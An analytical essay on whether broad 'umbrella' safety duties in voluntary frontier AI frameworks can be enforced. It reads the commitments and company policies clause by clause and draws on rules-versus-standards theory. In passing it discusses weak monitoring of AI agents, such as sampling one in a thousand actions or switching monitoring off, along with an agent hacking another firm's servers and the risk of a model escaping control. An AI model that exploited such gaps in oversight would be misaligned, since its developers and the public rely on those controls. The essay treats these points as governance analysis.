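# Umbrella Duties in Voluntary AI Safety Frameworks and Whether They Can Be Enforced

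## What an umbrella duty is and what enforcing one means

Companies that build the most capable AI systems publish safety frameworks, policies that set out how they will assess and limit severe risks from their models. Twelve companies had published one by December 2025, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). The frameworks share a general structure, which the policy writer Holden Karnofsky called the "if-then commitment": if a model has a certain dangerous capability, the developer must have certain protections in place.

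Some developers also make much broader promises, such as keeping to high standards or developing the technology safely. A promise like that is an umbrella duty, an obligation that covers all conduct under a code and sits above its specific rules. One example is in the text that six technology companies signed at the White House in September 2026, which makes every company "responsible for developing its own technology safely", as quoted in The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence*.

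People who draft codes like umbrella duties because no list of rules is ever complete. The usual objection combines two separate claims, that a company cannot break a promise nobody can define precisely and that nobody will hold it to a promise it made voluntarily. The objection also depends on the word "voluntary", which has several meanings.

### The three elements of a layered code

Suppose several AI developers agree to a code with three provisions. The first, the umbrella duty, requires each of them to maintain high safety standards at all times. The second is a specific rule that requires them to test every model for the ability to carry out cyberattacks before they release it. A person or body called the adjudicator decides whether a developer breached a duty. The third provision allows the adjudicator to find, in serious cases, that a developer's conduct endangered the public. This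 is a severe-breach finding, and it carries extra censure. The code of practice of the Association of the British Pharmaceutical Industry, ABPI (2024), has the same three kinds of provision.

The testing rule is specific enough that an engineer can read it the week before a launch and know whether the company has complied. An outsider who has the test records can do the same. But *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024), a study of how governments might regulate frontier AI, warns that specific rules can go out of date quickly and can lead to box-ticking. They can also leave risks unexamined, since a developer whose model passes a cyberattack test does not learn from it whether the model could help someone make a pathogen.

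Suppose a developer runs the required test, then uses the model internally for six months before release, with monitoring switched off because it slows the engineers down. The drafters thought of release as the dangerous moment and wrote no rule for internal use, so only the umbrella duty covers this conduct. If the adjudicator rules against the developer, that is a stand-alone breach, meaning the developer breached the umbrella duty without breaking any specific rule. If the developer had instead skipped the cyberattack test, the adjudicator could have ruled that it broke the testing rule and therefore also fell short of high standards, which would be a follow-on breach.

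Stand-alone breaches are better evidence than follow-on breaches that an umbrella duty has content of its own. A code can produce hundreds of follow-on breaches without showing that anyone can apply the umbrella duty by itself, because in each case a specific rule set out what the company had to do and what the adjudicator had to look for. If the adjudicator routinely adds the umbrella duty to every rule breach, the duty only makes each breach count for more.

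The severe-breach finding separates serious breaches from lesser ones. Without it, the record would show the same verdict, "breach", for a test report that arrived two days late and a release that managers knew to be dangerous. A separate verdict lets the adjudicator impose heavier sanctions for the dangerous release and spares the late filer the stigma. But "endangered the public" is a second broad standard, and it applies where a company has most to lose, so drafters who add such a finding probably need to say what conduct qualifies, as the British code does with a list of examples.

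### What "voluntary" can mean

People call nearly all AI safety commitments voluntary. The word can refer to any of four freedoms, and a company may have some of them without the others.

A company may be free to choose whether to join a framework. For example, no law required AI developers to sign the commitments of the 2024 Seoul summit. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), which compares AI governance arrangements, describes these commitments as "voluntary pledges by self-selected participants". The developer that most needs the duty may therefore choose not to join.

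A signatory may also be free to leave the code. If it can resign on the day a complaint arrives, the adjudicator has authority only over companies that are willing to be judged. A code can address this by keeping departing members subject to any case already open and by making membership worth keeping.

Developers' freedom to rewrite the text sets AI frameworks apart from most industry codes. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* examined arrangements in which laboratories design their own commitments, define the risks, choose the evaluation criteria and revise the text unilaterally. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored twelve developers' frameworks against 65 criteria from established risk-management standards. It documents revisions that made commitments weaker or less specific, and concludes that some developers appear to have made them without explanation.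 An umbrella duty offers some protection against such changes, but little if the developer can delete that duty too. If the invented code let a developer delete the testing rule, the duty to maintain high standards would remain, and an adjudicator could ask whether the deletion was consistent with it.

Finally, a company may be free of legal consequence, meaning that no court or regulator can act if it breaks its word. This does not follow from the freedom to join, though people tend to infer it. A company that had no obligation to publish a safety promise may still be legally liable for misleading people with it. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* notes that company frameworks have also shaped binding rules in the European Union, California and New York. Voluntary commitments can therefore later become legal obligations.

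The freedoms combine differently in different arrangements:

| Arrangement | Free to join? | Free to leave? | Free to rewrite? | Free of legal consequence? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A developer's own framework | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not entirely: a public authority may treat it as a claim to the public |
| An industry code with an adjudicator | Yes | Yes, at the cost of membership | Not by one company alone | Largely, unless a public body stands behind the code |
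| A framework that a statute makes binding | No | Only by leaving the law's scope | Possibly, if the statute allows revision | No |

The bottom row makes sense because a legislature can require a developer to follow its framework and still let the developer decide what the framework contains. Such a framework is binding in one sense and voluntary in another, so people debating whether it is "really" voluntary can't settle the question until they say whether they mean the freedom to choose its contents or the freedom not to follow it.

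### Routes of enforcement, from weakest to strongest

A journalist, a researcher or a former employee can publicize a developer's failure to meet its own duty without anyone's permission, and the developer may lose customers, recruits or political goodwill. But the critic needs facts, and the company holds most of them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* acknowledges that published documents alone could not settle whether developers follow their commitments in practice.

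An audit goes further because the auditor can see inside the company. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), outside assessments of whether AI developers comply with their frameworks remain limited, and no standardised external audits exist. Jonas Schuett has argued that developers also need internal auditors, because pausing development is so expensive that companies have strong incentives to comply only superficially. Both kinds of auditor can report what they find but have no power to punish. They also need criteria to measure against, so somebody must write these down before an auditor can check whether a developer meets "high standards".

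A private adjudicator can rule on a complaint and impose sanctions that the companies accepted in advance. The authority that administers the British medicines code, the PMCPA, lists sanctions in *Sanctions* that range from a written undertaking to stop to expulsion from the trade association. Private schemes have no stronger sanction than expulsion, so they often rely on a public backstop, a government body or law that can act when private enforcement fails. AI developers have nothing comparable. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* found no forum where they must justify their safety decisions.

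A developer can also write the duty into a contract with a customer, an investor or a government department. The other party can then sue if the developer breaches it, and a court can award damages or sometimes order the developer to perform the duty. This is a stronger remedy than expulsion from a membership group, but it usually protects only the parties to the contract. A hospital that loses its network to a runaway AI agent, for example, probably has no contract with the developer.

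The next step up is a deception claim by a public authority. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (the national consumer-protection regulator) or a state attorney general can argue that a company told the public one thing and did another. The authority must prove that the company's statements were misleading, but not that its models were unsafe. California's attorney general took this route in November 2026, when he called OpenAI's promises about safety and security deceptive (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). His separate public nuisance claim would not need a promise at all, so it does not enforce an umbrella duty. Broad duties are harder to enforce through deception claims because a court may consider them puffery, which means statements too general or promotional to treat as a promise or a factual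 claim. "We maintain high standards" is at obvious risk of this.

The highest level of enforcement is a statute that requires a company to follow its own framework. Departing from the framework is then itself unlawful, and nobody has to show that the public was misled. California's Senate Bill 53, for example, requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it. The law firm Jenner & Block called the act "the nation's first law regulating frontier AI model developers" in *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025).

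A stronger enforcement route is not always better for an umbrella duty. Critics can invoke even the loosest promise in public, whereas a deception claim needs a statement that could turn out false. Penalties for breaking a framework also give its developer a reason to put less in it, and a broad promise of uncertain scope is a natural one to cut. The legal routes can still be a good idea, but any assessment of them should consider how they change the text of frameworks as well as the penalties they impose.

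### Vague and unenforced

A duty is vague if nobody can tell what breaches it, and unenforced if nobody has the power or the will to act on a breach. Critics of voluntary frameworks often make both complaints together, but either can be true without the other.

The testing rule in the invented code is clear, but it is unenforced if no outsider may see the test records. The duty to maintain high standards is much less clear, yet companies do face rulings on it. The recent cases in PMCPA's *Clause 5 High Standards and Suitability* include breaches of a duty in those words, alongside breaches of specific rules. Duball observed in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody had announced an enforcement mechanism for the September 2026 pledge. He was describing a missing institution, which more precise wording would not have supplied.

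Vagueness and lack of enforcement need different remedies. Worked examples, guidance and published decisions make a duty less vague. Enforcement requires somebody with access to the facts, authority to rule and a reason to use that authority. Schuett and colleagues favour starting with high-level principles for frontier AI, provided that regulators and third parties closely oversee how developers comply. They also argue that governments should not rely on industry self-regulation, since developers' incentives diverge from the public interest. Their argument therefore supports broad duties with an overseer, and offers much less support for a company that writes a broad duty and then judges its own compliance.

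The two complaints are linked because an authority that doubts it could win a case on a vague duty will hesitate to bring one, and without cases, adjudicators make no decisions that would clarify the duty. A code can remain in this state for years. So the vagueness of an untried duty is weak evidence of how vague it would remain if somebody began to apply it.

A duty can be broad without being vague. "Never delete a safety log" could apply to every team in a company and still leave little doubt about what breaches it. An umbrella duty is broad by design, but how vague it is depends on how many realistic cases competent people would disagree about. They may agree, for example, that switching off the monitoring on a dangerous model is a breach.

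### Four tests

Four tests follow from these distinctions, and the rest of the discussion applies them.

Adjudicators should be able to apply the duty consistently, so that several competent people given the same facts would mostly reach the same ruling. Some disagreement in marginal cases is tolerable, since specific rules produce it too.

A duty gives fair notice if a company could have known beforehand that its conduct was forbidden. Fair notice is different from consistency, because an adjudicator who followed unpublished guidelines might rule consistently and still take every company by surprise. Notice is seldom a problem in a follow-on breach, because the specific rule already gave it. In a stand-alone breach, the company had only the umbrella duty to guide it, and perhaps earlier decisions and ordinary professional practice.

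Enforcement also requires that a finding have consequences large enough for the company to care about, such as a fine, a court order, an audit or an embarrassing advertisement in the trade press. A duty that passes the tests of consistency and notice can still fail this one if nobody can make a finding.

Whether a duty changes conduct is the hardest of the four to establish, because it requires a comparison with what the company would have done without the duty. A company may treat every penalty as a cost of doing business and carry on as before. A duty with no formal sanction may still alter behaviour if employees cite it in meetings and managers would rather not argue with them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* points out that a framework that promises little may belong to a developer with strong internal processes, so the wording of a promise is a poor guide to what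 the developer does.

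## What the AI frameworks say, read clause by clause

Nearly every AI safety framework has a sentence broad enough to serve as an umbrella duty, and all of them have some specific rules. They differ more in who decides whether a company broke a rule, what happens if it did, and who can change the wording. Small drafting choices also matter, since a duty that begins "we believe" gives an adjudicator less basis for finding a breach than one that begins "each company will".

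### The commitments of 2023 and 2024

In July 2023 seven American companies gave the Biden White House voluntary commitments that Associated Press' *Google, Meta, other tech companies agree on Biden’s AI safeguards* (2023) described as "meant to ensure their AI products are safe before release". The safety part of the document was based on a broad duty to make products safe before offering them to the public. The eight undertakings included red-teaming, in which testers look for a model's weaknesses by trying to make it do harm, and protecting unreleased models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained system. The document gave nobody the job of deciding whether a company had kept its commitments, and it set no consequence for breaking them.

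The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which sixteen companies made at the Seoul summit in May 2024, were stricter in that, read literally, they include a promise to stop. Each company promised to publish a safety framework, to set thresholds above which a model's risks would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risks below them. But each company set its own thresholds, and the Seoul text has no procedure for challenging a threshold that is too high or a company's failure to publish a framework.

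### The Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities

The newest shared text is the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, the White House pledge of 29 September 2026. President Trump signed it with leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Its umbrella duty is the opening statement, which makes each company responsible for safe development and adds that the work should earn the trust of customers and the public.

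In the text of that statement quoted by the news agency ANI, the signatories "believe" that every company has this responsibility. Near the end they add that "each of our companies are committed to doing this", where "this" means implementing the controls and audits listed in between. On a strict reading, the companies promised the controls and audits but stated the duty to develop safely as a shared opinion. An adjudicator could use the opening to interpret the rest of the document, but would struggle to find that a company had breached the opening alone.

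The commitments come in four layers. The first requires each company to have "robust internal controls" that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether a model pursues the aims its developers intend) during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. It also requires the company to "ensure" that its models do not hack or access technical systems "in unintended ways". The second layer is an internal team that checks whether the controls work, and the third is an independent external auditor or evaluator that does the same. The fourth is an independent board committee that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems identified.

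The hacking clause comes closest in the document to a rule that a company could clearly break. It uses the word "ensure", which requires a result, so a company whose agent broke into another firm's servers could not easily defend itself by saying it had tried hard to prevent this. The signatories had a recent example in mind, since Duball traces the latest push for safety to the hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

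"Robust" is harder to apply. ANI and The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) together quote most of the document, and the quoted passages don't define the word. Using a monitoring system that catches nine in ten dangerous actions might be adequate for a chatbot but negligent for an agent that can access an electricity grid. The drafters could have referred to a published standard, or required each signatory to match the best practice among the others. Either would have given an auditor a starting point while leaving room for judgment.

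The phrase "as intended" has a worse problem, because it lets each company set the standard for its own audit. The internal team and the external auditor both check whether the controls operate as intended, but neither has to check whether the controls are good enough. If a developer decides to review one in every thousand of its agents' actions and its system does so, the auditor can truthfully report that the control operates as intended, even if the sample is far too small to catch an attack.

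Each company also chooses its own auditor, since the third layer only requires it to "partner with" an independent one. The quoted passages have no rule on who pays the auditor or whether anyone outside the company sees the results. Two companies could therefore both comply even if the external check is demanding at one and close to a formality at the other.

The Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* judged that the commitments do not appear to go much further than the companies' earlier promises. Anthropic and OpenAI, for example, had recently said that they would embed external evaluators with "employee-like access", which goes beyond the third layer. The newsletter put more weight on the companies' promise to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. Rivals that coordinate the pace of their work may break antitrust law, and a document signed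 by the president might give them some protection. The meetings could also reduce the vagueness by producing a standard that defines "robust" in terms an outsider can check.

*The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026) describes the document as a positive step in many ways and a path toward a self-regulation standard. Its signatories also presented it as unfinished. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called it a start, as Duball reported, and the text says that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations." Public enforcement looks uncertain for now. When Trump listed the agencies that could deal with bad actors, he named the Department of Justice, the FBI and the CIA. Duball noted that he left out the Federal Trade Commission, which could bring a deception claim.

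### General words and numbered measures in the EU Code

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, has more careful general wording. Its Safety and Security chapter, for developers of the most capable models, contains ten commitments, each with numbered measures. Developers choose whether to sign, though the code is tied to a binding statute, the EU AI Act.

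The chapter uses broad terms within individual commitments rather than setting one overarching duty to be safe. In the first commitment, a signatory agrees to adopt a "state-of-the-art" safety framework, and the measures beneath it cover creating, implementing and updating that framework. Another commitment calls for "appropriate" safety mitigations throughout a model's life, and its measures give examples such as filtering training data and monitoring a model's inputs and outputs. An assessor therefore has to decide both whether the signatory took the steps in the measures and whether the result was good enough to count as "state-of-the-art" or "appropriate".

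The code's glossary helps with the second question. "Appropriate" means, in substance, suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing large-scale risks, whether through best practice, the state of the art or something newer. "State of the art" means the forefront of relevant research, governance and technology, which goes beyond best practice. Applying these definitions still requires judgment, but the assessor can use a standard outside the company: what the best-informed people in the field are doing at the time. A developer that tests for biological risk with a method the field abandoned a year earlier would have trouble calling its work state of the art. This standard works less well if every developer neglects the same risk, because even the most advanced work on that risk will then be limited.

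Other measures need hardly any interpretation. After a serious incident, a signatory must send the EU's AI Office an initial report within two days if the event seriously disrupted critical infrastructure, and within ten days if somebody died. Anyone could tell whether a report was late by checking the dates. The chapter thus contains both precise and broad rules, and the broad wording matters mostly where the drafters could not fix a number.

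Early drafts of the code attached key performance indicators to the measures to show in a standard form whether a signatory was complying, but the final text has none. The AI Act permitted their removal, as it calls for such indicators in codes of practice only "as appropriate". The Commission presented the third draft, in March 2025, as more streamlined, so simplification was probably one reason for dropping them.

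The indicators may also have been dropped because they would have measured the wrong thing or gone out of date. An indicator that counted hours of external testing would measure effort, and a developer could log the hours while learning little. An indicator tied to a particular benchmark would stop being informative once models reached the top score. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* makes a similar point about AI assessment in general, finding "no settled science" and benchmarks that saturate. Dropping the indicators kept the code from ageing quickly but left more to the AI Office's reading of "appropriate".

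### The companies' own frameworks

The frameworks of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic are much more technically detailed than the shared pledges, but subject to less outside control. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework sorts dangerous capabilities into "High" and "Critical". Before release, a model with a High capability needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. A model with a Critical capability also needs safeguards during development. The framework defines severe harm unusually precisely, as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, but is much less precise about what counts as "sufficiently". An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations on that question, and the company's leadership decides.

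Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, revised in September 2025, uses "critical capability levels", points at which a model could cause severe harm without further protection. When a model reaches one, the company prepares a safety case, a structured argument that it has reduced the risk to an acceptable level, and reviews it before an external launch. The umbrella duty is in effect to make the risk "acceptable", and again the company that wants to launch the model decides whether it has done so.

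Anthropic used to have the most categorical promise. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the original policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures to keep the risks "below acceptable levels". The AI Safety Level Standards, which are sets of technical and operational safeguards, spelled out the details of that promise. The original policy was therefore fairly close to a layered code, with specific rules under a broad duty, and it said that Anthropic would stop if it fell short.

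Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), in effect from 24 February 2026, has a different structure. It begins with recommendations for the whole industry, then covers a Frontier Safety Roadmap and Risk Reports, with provisions for external review. It drops the earlier pledge to pause if safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic (2026) said it wanted to keep what had worked well and make its decisions more transparent and accountable.

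The rewrite makes parts of the policy easier to check. Anyone can see whether a Risk Report appeared when it was due, and an external reviewer can criticize its reasoning. But unlike the old promise, a report on a risk doesn't oblige the company to reduce it. A company could publish an honest, well-reviewed report that its safeguards are inadequate and still carry on if a rival was close behind.

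A reasonable argument for the change is that if one careful developer stops and the others do not, it loses its influence and the dangerous models arrive anyway. That argument depends on the pause achieving very little, but a pause by a leading company might also have encouraged regulators or shamed competitors. It is hard to know which effect would have been larger, and Anthropic has removed the rule that would have tested this.

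### Clauses about rivals

OpenAI's framework, like Anthropic's, makes its safety requirements depend on other companies. OpenAI may adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a system with a High or Critical capability and no comparable protection. It must first confirm rigorously that this has happened and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

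Those conditions are worth having, but outsiders could check only some of them. They could see whether a public announcement had been made. To judge whether OpenAI's safeguards are still better than a competitor's, they would need confidential information from both companies, and the framework gives the competitor no reason to share its own.

Google DeepMind took a looser approach in the February 2025 version of its framework. It wrote that its adoption of the protocols may depend on whether other organisations in the field adopt similar ones, but it set no test for how many have to fall short, or by how much, before Google may do the same. Before the February rewrite, a footnote in Anthropic's policy already allowed the company to lower its required safeguards if a rival was about to pass a dangerous threshold without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall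 risk and press the US government to regulate. Version 3.0 has a separate appendix on competitors, as does Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July.

The argument for these clauses is that one company's restraint prevents little harm once an equally capable and less protected model is available to everyone. This is plausible for some risks. If a rival's model already gives anyone detailed help with a cyberattack, refusing the same request may make little difference. The argument is less plausible for the risk that a model escapes its developer's control, because every additional poorly guarded model is another chance of escape.

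The company that wants to relax its requirements also decides whether a rival's conduct justifies it, which is a problem for an umbrella duty. Two developers could each lower their standards and cite the other as the reason. An adjudicator with access to both companies could find out which moved first and whether the second needed to follow, but nobody currently has that access.

### Who may rewrite the text

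A developer that doesn't want to invoke a clause about rivals can usually change its framework instead. Anthropic's framework went from version 3.0 to 3.4 in under five months. Some of the changes increased outside scrutiny. According to Anthropic's published revision log, version 3.2 allowed the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees that helps choose the company's directors, to request external review of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers. Earlier that month, the company had replaced a completed roadmap goal, to launch a set of ambitious research projects, with more detailed goals for those projects.

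A revision is not in itself evidence of bad faith, since a framework that nobody could revise would soon describe models that no longer exist. A public log makes changes visible, but it does not stop a company from weakening a rule shortly before it would have applied, which is the case that matters most for enforcement. A notice period for any change that lowers a requirement, with the old text still applying to models already in training, would provide modest protection. The company could still rewrite its policy, but employees and customers would have time to object, and an adjudicator would know which version to use.

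Shared texts are more stable, since no signatory can alter the Joint Commitment or the EU Code on its own. The EU Code's protection is only partial, because each signatory writes the safety framework that the code requires. A developer can't delete the duty to have a state-of-the-art framework, but it can propose a less demanding account of the state of the art.

### The missing parts

Compared with the three-part code described earlier, and with the machinery needed to enforce it, the texts look like this:

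| Text | Umbrella duty | Specific rules | Severe-breach finding | Adjudicator | Sanction | Who may change it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | Make products safe before release | Eight undertakings | None | None | None | No procedure |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Manage severe risks effectively | Publish a framework, set thresholds, stop if risks exceed them | None | None | None | No procedure |
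| EU Code, safety chapter, 2025 | No single duty; broad words inside the commitments | Numbered measures, some with deadlines | None | EU AI Office | Through the AI Act | An EU review process |
| Joint Commitment, 2026 | Develop technology safely, stated as a belief | Four layers of controls and audits | None in the quoted passages | None | None announced | No procedure in the quoted passages |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | "Sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm | Safeguards for High and Critical capabilities | None | Company leadership | None | OpenAI |
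| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Keep risks acceptable | Capability levels and safety cases | None | Company governance bodies | None | Google |
| Anthropic, version 3.4, July 2026 | Mitigate catastrophic risks, as the policy's purpose | Risk Reports, roadmap, external review | No heading for one | The company, with outside reviewers of some reports | No heading for one | Anthropic |

Several of the texts use words like "serious" and "critical", which could be mistaken for entries in the column for severe-breach findings. The EU Code's "serious incident" is a category of harm. Because a careful developer could suffer one and a reckless developer could avoid one by luck, it can't serve as a ruling that a company's conduct was especially bad. OpenAI's "Critical" describes what a model can do, and a company doesn't breach the framework just because its model reaches that level.

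Anthropic's policy before the 2026 rewrite came closest to separating serious breaches from minor ones. It had the Responsible Scaling Officer update the board on substantial cases of noncompliance, but this distinction was internal and led to no public finding. All three developers have detailed scales for how dangerous a model is but have given little thought to ranking breaches by seriousness.

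The more basic gap is the lack of an adjudicator, because a severe-breach finding would be of limited use until somebody has the job of making it. Only the EU Code has an adjudicator outside the companies. An internal committee may be conscientious and may know the models better than any outsider would, but it has to rule against colleagues, often just before a launch the company has promised to investors. It also seldom publishes its reasons, so its decisions do little to clarify what "robust" or "acceptable" means for the next case.

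### The proposed standards body

The most developed plan for an outside body came from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* (14 July 2026), he proposed that the United States create a standards body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private self-regulator for American brokers. The industry funds FINRA, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervises it, and FINRA enforces its own general-conduct rule.

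The new body would set benchmarks for classing models as "frontier", then test those models for dangerous capabilities in cybersecurity, biology and other areas. Developers would at first share their models voluntarily, up to thirty days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, models would have to pass them before being deployed in the US market. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers if the danger became serious enough. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) opens with this feature.

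The proposal is stronger on enforcement than the existing texts because it has an outside judge and, in its second stage, a sanction. A developer whose model failed the test could not sell it in the United States. The proposal is weaker on umbrella duties. Hassabis would have the body encourage good practice, such as vetting key staff and funding safety research properly, but a developer could ignore that encouragement and still pass the test. The proposal also has no severe-breach finding. The phrase "up to thirty days" sets a maximum but no minimum, so in the voluntary stage a developer could hand over its model the day before launch and still comply.

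Hassabis argued that such a body could keep up with a fast-moving technology by updating its evaluations perhaps every quarter and paying enough to attract technical experts. He also wanted it to eventually write secret tests, so that developers could not train their models to pass them. The Council on Foreign Relations article accepted that such a body, reporting to the SEC, could be a reasonable answer to a real coordination problem. According to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*, the heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI endorsed the plan within a day or so, while Dario Amodei of Anthropic preferred a federal agency with statutory power to block unsafe models.

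For a short time the government seemed likely to take part. Bloomberg reported in July that the White House was reviewing a proposal modeled on FINRA, and Fortune (2026) relayed that the SEC would oversee the body. But Zuckerberg reportedly advised Trump against the idea, according to *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* (Gold, 2026). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that by late September the three companies were planning to go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch by the end of the year or early in 2027. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) also noted that the companies had first wanted federal oversight but were now designing their own authority.

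An aggregator reported in October that the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA) had launched. Neither the companies nor any major news outlet appears to have confirmed this, so it is safer to treat SAFA as a plan.

SAFA's reported tasks would address some of the gaps in the Joint Commitment. Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog*, which relays The Information's account, lists guidelines for reporting safety incidents, qualifications for independent auditors, and a definition of how developers' voluntary safety commitments should work in practice. That definition could turn "robust internal controls" into criteria that an auditor can apply. The working group had not settled whether SAFA should test models itself. The account mentions no power to hear complaints against members or punish them, so SAFA might clarify the duties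 without enforcing them.

Aidan Gomez, who runs Cohere, a smaller Canadian AI company, accused the dominant American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. According to CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body*, he accepted that AI needs guardrails and said the dispute was over who writes them, who takes part and whose interests they protect. Gomez has a commercial interest in saying so, but his concern is fair. Requiring expensive audits would cost a large company a small share of its revenue but might keep a small company out of the market. Hassabis's version offered some protection by putting independent experts and open-source representatives on the board and exempting models below the frontier. But the body itself would decide where the frontier begins, so the value of that exemption depends on who controls the board.

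Control of the board is also a problem at FINRA, the model the companies chose to copy. The Council on Foreign Relations article compares developers that fund their own evaluators with the banks and other issuers that paid credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. FINRA reduces the risk of industry control by requiring public governors to outnumber industry representatives, though the article notes concerns that conflicts of interest among the public members can still shift the board's priorities. The article recommends that AI companies' money should not pay for defining "safe" and "tested", and that the industry should fund shared testing equipment instead.

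Probably the most serious objection came from Graham Steele of the Roosevelt Institute, who pointed out in September 2026 that finance has public oversight above its self-regulators. The SEC reviews FINRA's rules and hears appeals from its disciplinary decisions, and the law requires most brokers who deal with the public to be members. A broker expelled from FINRA therefore loses the right to do that business. Without a similar law, a developer expelled from SAFA could go on releasing models. Congress could change this, but until then the companies would be copying FINRA's structure without the public powers that make brokers obey it.

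## The theory of general standards and specific rules

The drafters of an AI safety framework must decide how much to settle in advance, whether or not the body that applies it has public powers. They could list the tests a developer has to run, or they could require only that models be safe and leave the adjudicator to decide whether a model meets that requirement. Legal theorists and economists have debated this choice for decades. Few had AI in mind, but their work gives reasons to expect an umbrella duty to succeed under some conditions and fail under others.

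### Before or after the conduct

*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) distinguishes rules from standards by when their content is decided. A rule's content is decided before anyone acts, while an adjudicator decides a standard's content afterwards, when applying it. A speed limit of 55 miles an hour is a rule, while a ban on driving at an "excessive" speed is a standard, because a driver may learn only in court what counted as excessive on that road in that weather. An umbrella duty is a very broad standard.

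Under both rules and standards, somebody has to work out what people ought to do. Whoever writes a rule does this once. Under a standard, everyone who wants to comply has to do it before acting, and the adjudicator does it again if there is a dispute. Rules therefore take more work to write and standards take more work to apply, so the better choice depends on how often the question comes up. Suppose a good protocol for cyberattack tests takes 100 units of work to write, and each release without one takes an extra 5 units in expert advice and argument. The protocol breaks even after twenty releases. If the question arises only three times, writing the protocol wastes 85 units. Rules also work poorly for conduct that is frequent but varied, because each variant needs its own rule.

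On Kaplow's argument, a rule suits pre-release testing because the testing recurs with every model in much the same form. A standard is better suited to deciding whether to halt a training run after an agent does something nobody has seen before. Kaplow also pointed out that people are more likely to follow a law if they can easily find out what it requires. A rule can therefore change conduct more than a standard does, even if a court would later interpret the standard to require the same thing.

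Published rulings narrow the cost gap between general standards and specific rules. Once an adjudicator has decided that running a dangerous model with monitoring switched off is a breach, the next developer can read the decision instead of paying for an analysis. A stand-alone breach may therefore be expensive to establish only the first time.

Kaplow's comparison assumes that costs are public knowledge, which they often aren't. A developer knows far better than an adjudicator what a safeguard would have cost, so under a standard it can exaggerate the expense and argue that leaving the safeguard out was reasonable. A rule that requires the safeguard prevents this argument. The comparison also assumes that a rule's author can work out good content by spending enough money. In 2024 no amount of spending would have produced a reliable test of whether a model would deceive its developer, so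 nobody could have weighed the cost of writing a rule based on such a test.

### How to compare two wordings

Diver's *The Optimal Precision of Administrative Rules* (1983) proposed three measures for comparing the wording of provisions. A provision is transparent if its words have a well-defined meaning that its audience shares, accessible if people can apply it to a concrete situation without excessive effort, and congruent if applying it produces the conduct that the policymaker wanted.

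His main example was the retirement of airline pilots. The policymaker wants a pilot to retire when the expected cost of accidents exceeds the cost of training a replacement. One wording of the rule bars anyone over sixty from flying. It is perfectly transparent, but it grounds many safe pilots and may let some dangerous younger ones continue. A second bars anyone who poses "an unreasonable risk of an accident". This seems to match the policymaker's aim, but people will interpret it in different ways. A third sets out tables that combine age, experience, blood pressure, eyesight and other measurements. The tables may separate safe pilots from dangerous ones quite accurately, but they are laborious to use.

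Compromises tend to bring back one of these faults. An exemption for "reasonably healthy" pilots over sixty makes the age limit vague. Listing the factors relevant to "unreasonable risk" helps little if nobody states how much each one counts. The EU Code's examples of "appropriate" mitigations have this weakness, since they identify kinds of safeguard for a developer to consider but not how much of each is enough.

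Diver warned against judging a provision by its words alone. If every pilot and inspector understood "unreasonable risk" to mean "over sixty", the two wordings would be equally transparent. He suggested asking a sample of the audience to apply a provision to hypothetical cases. The share of respondents who agree with each other would measure transparency, the share who give the policymaker's intended answer would measure congruence, and the time they take would measure accessibility. He thought these measures were only proxies, and expensive ones, but they would be affordable for a code with a few dozen members. Its drafters could ask safety engineers from several companies to apply "high safety standards" to twenty cases and see where they disagree before anyone's reputation depends on the answer.

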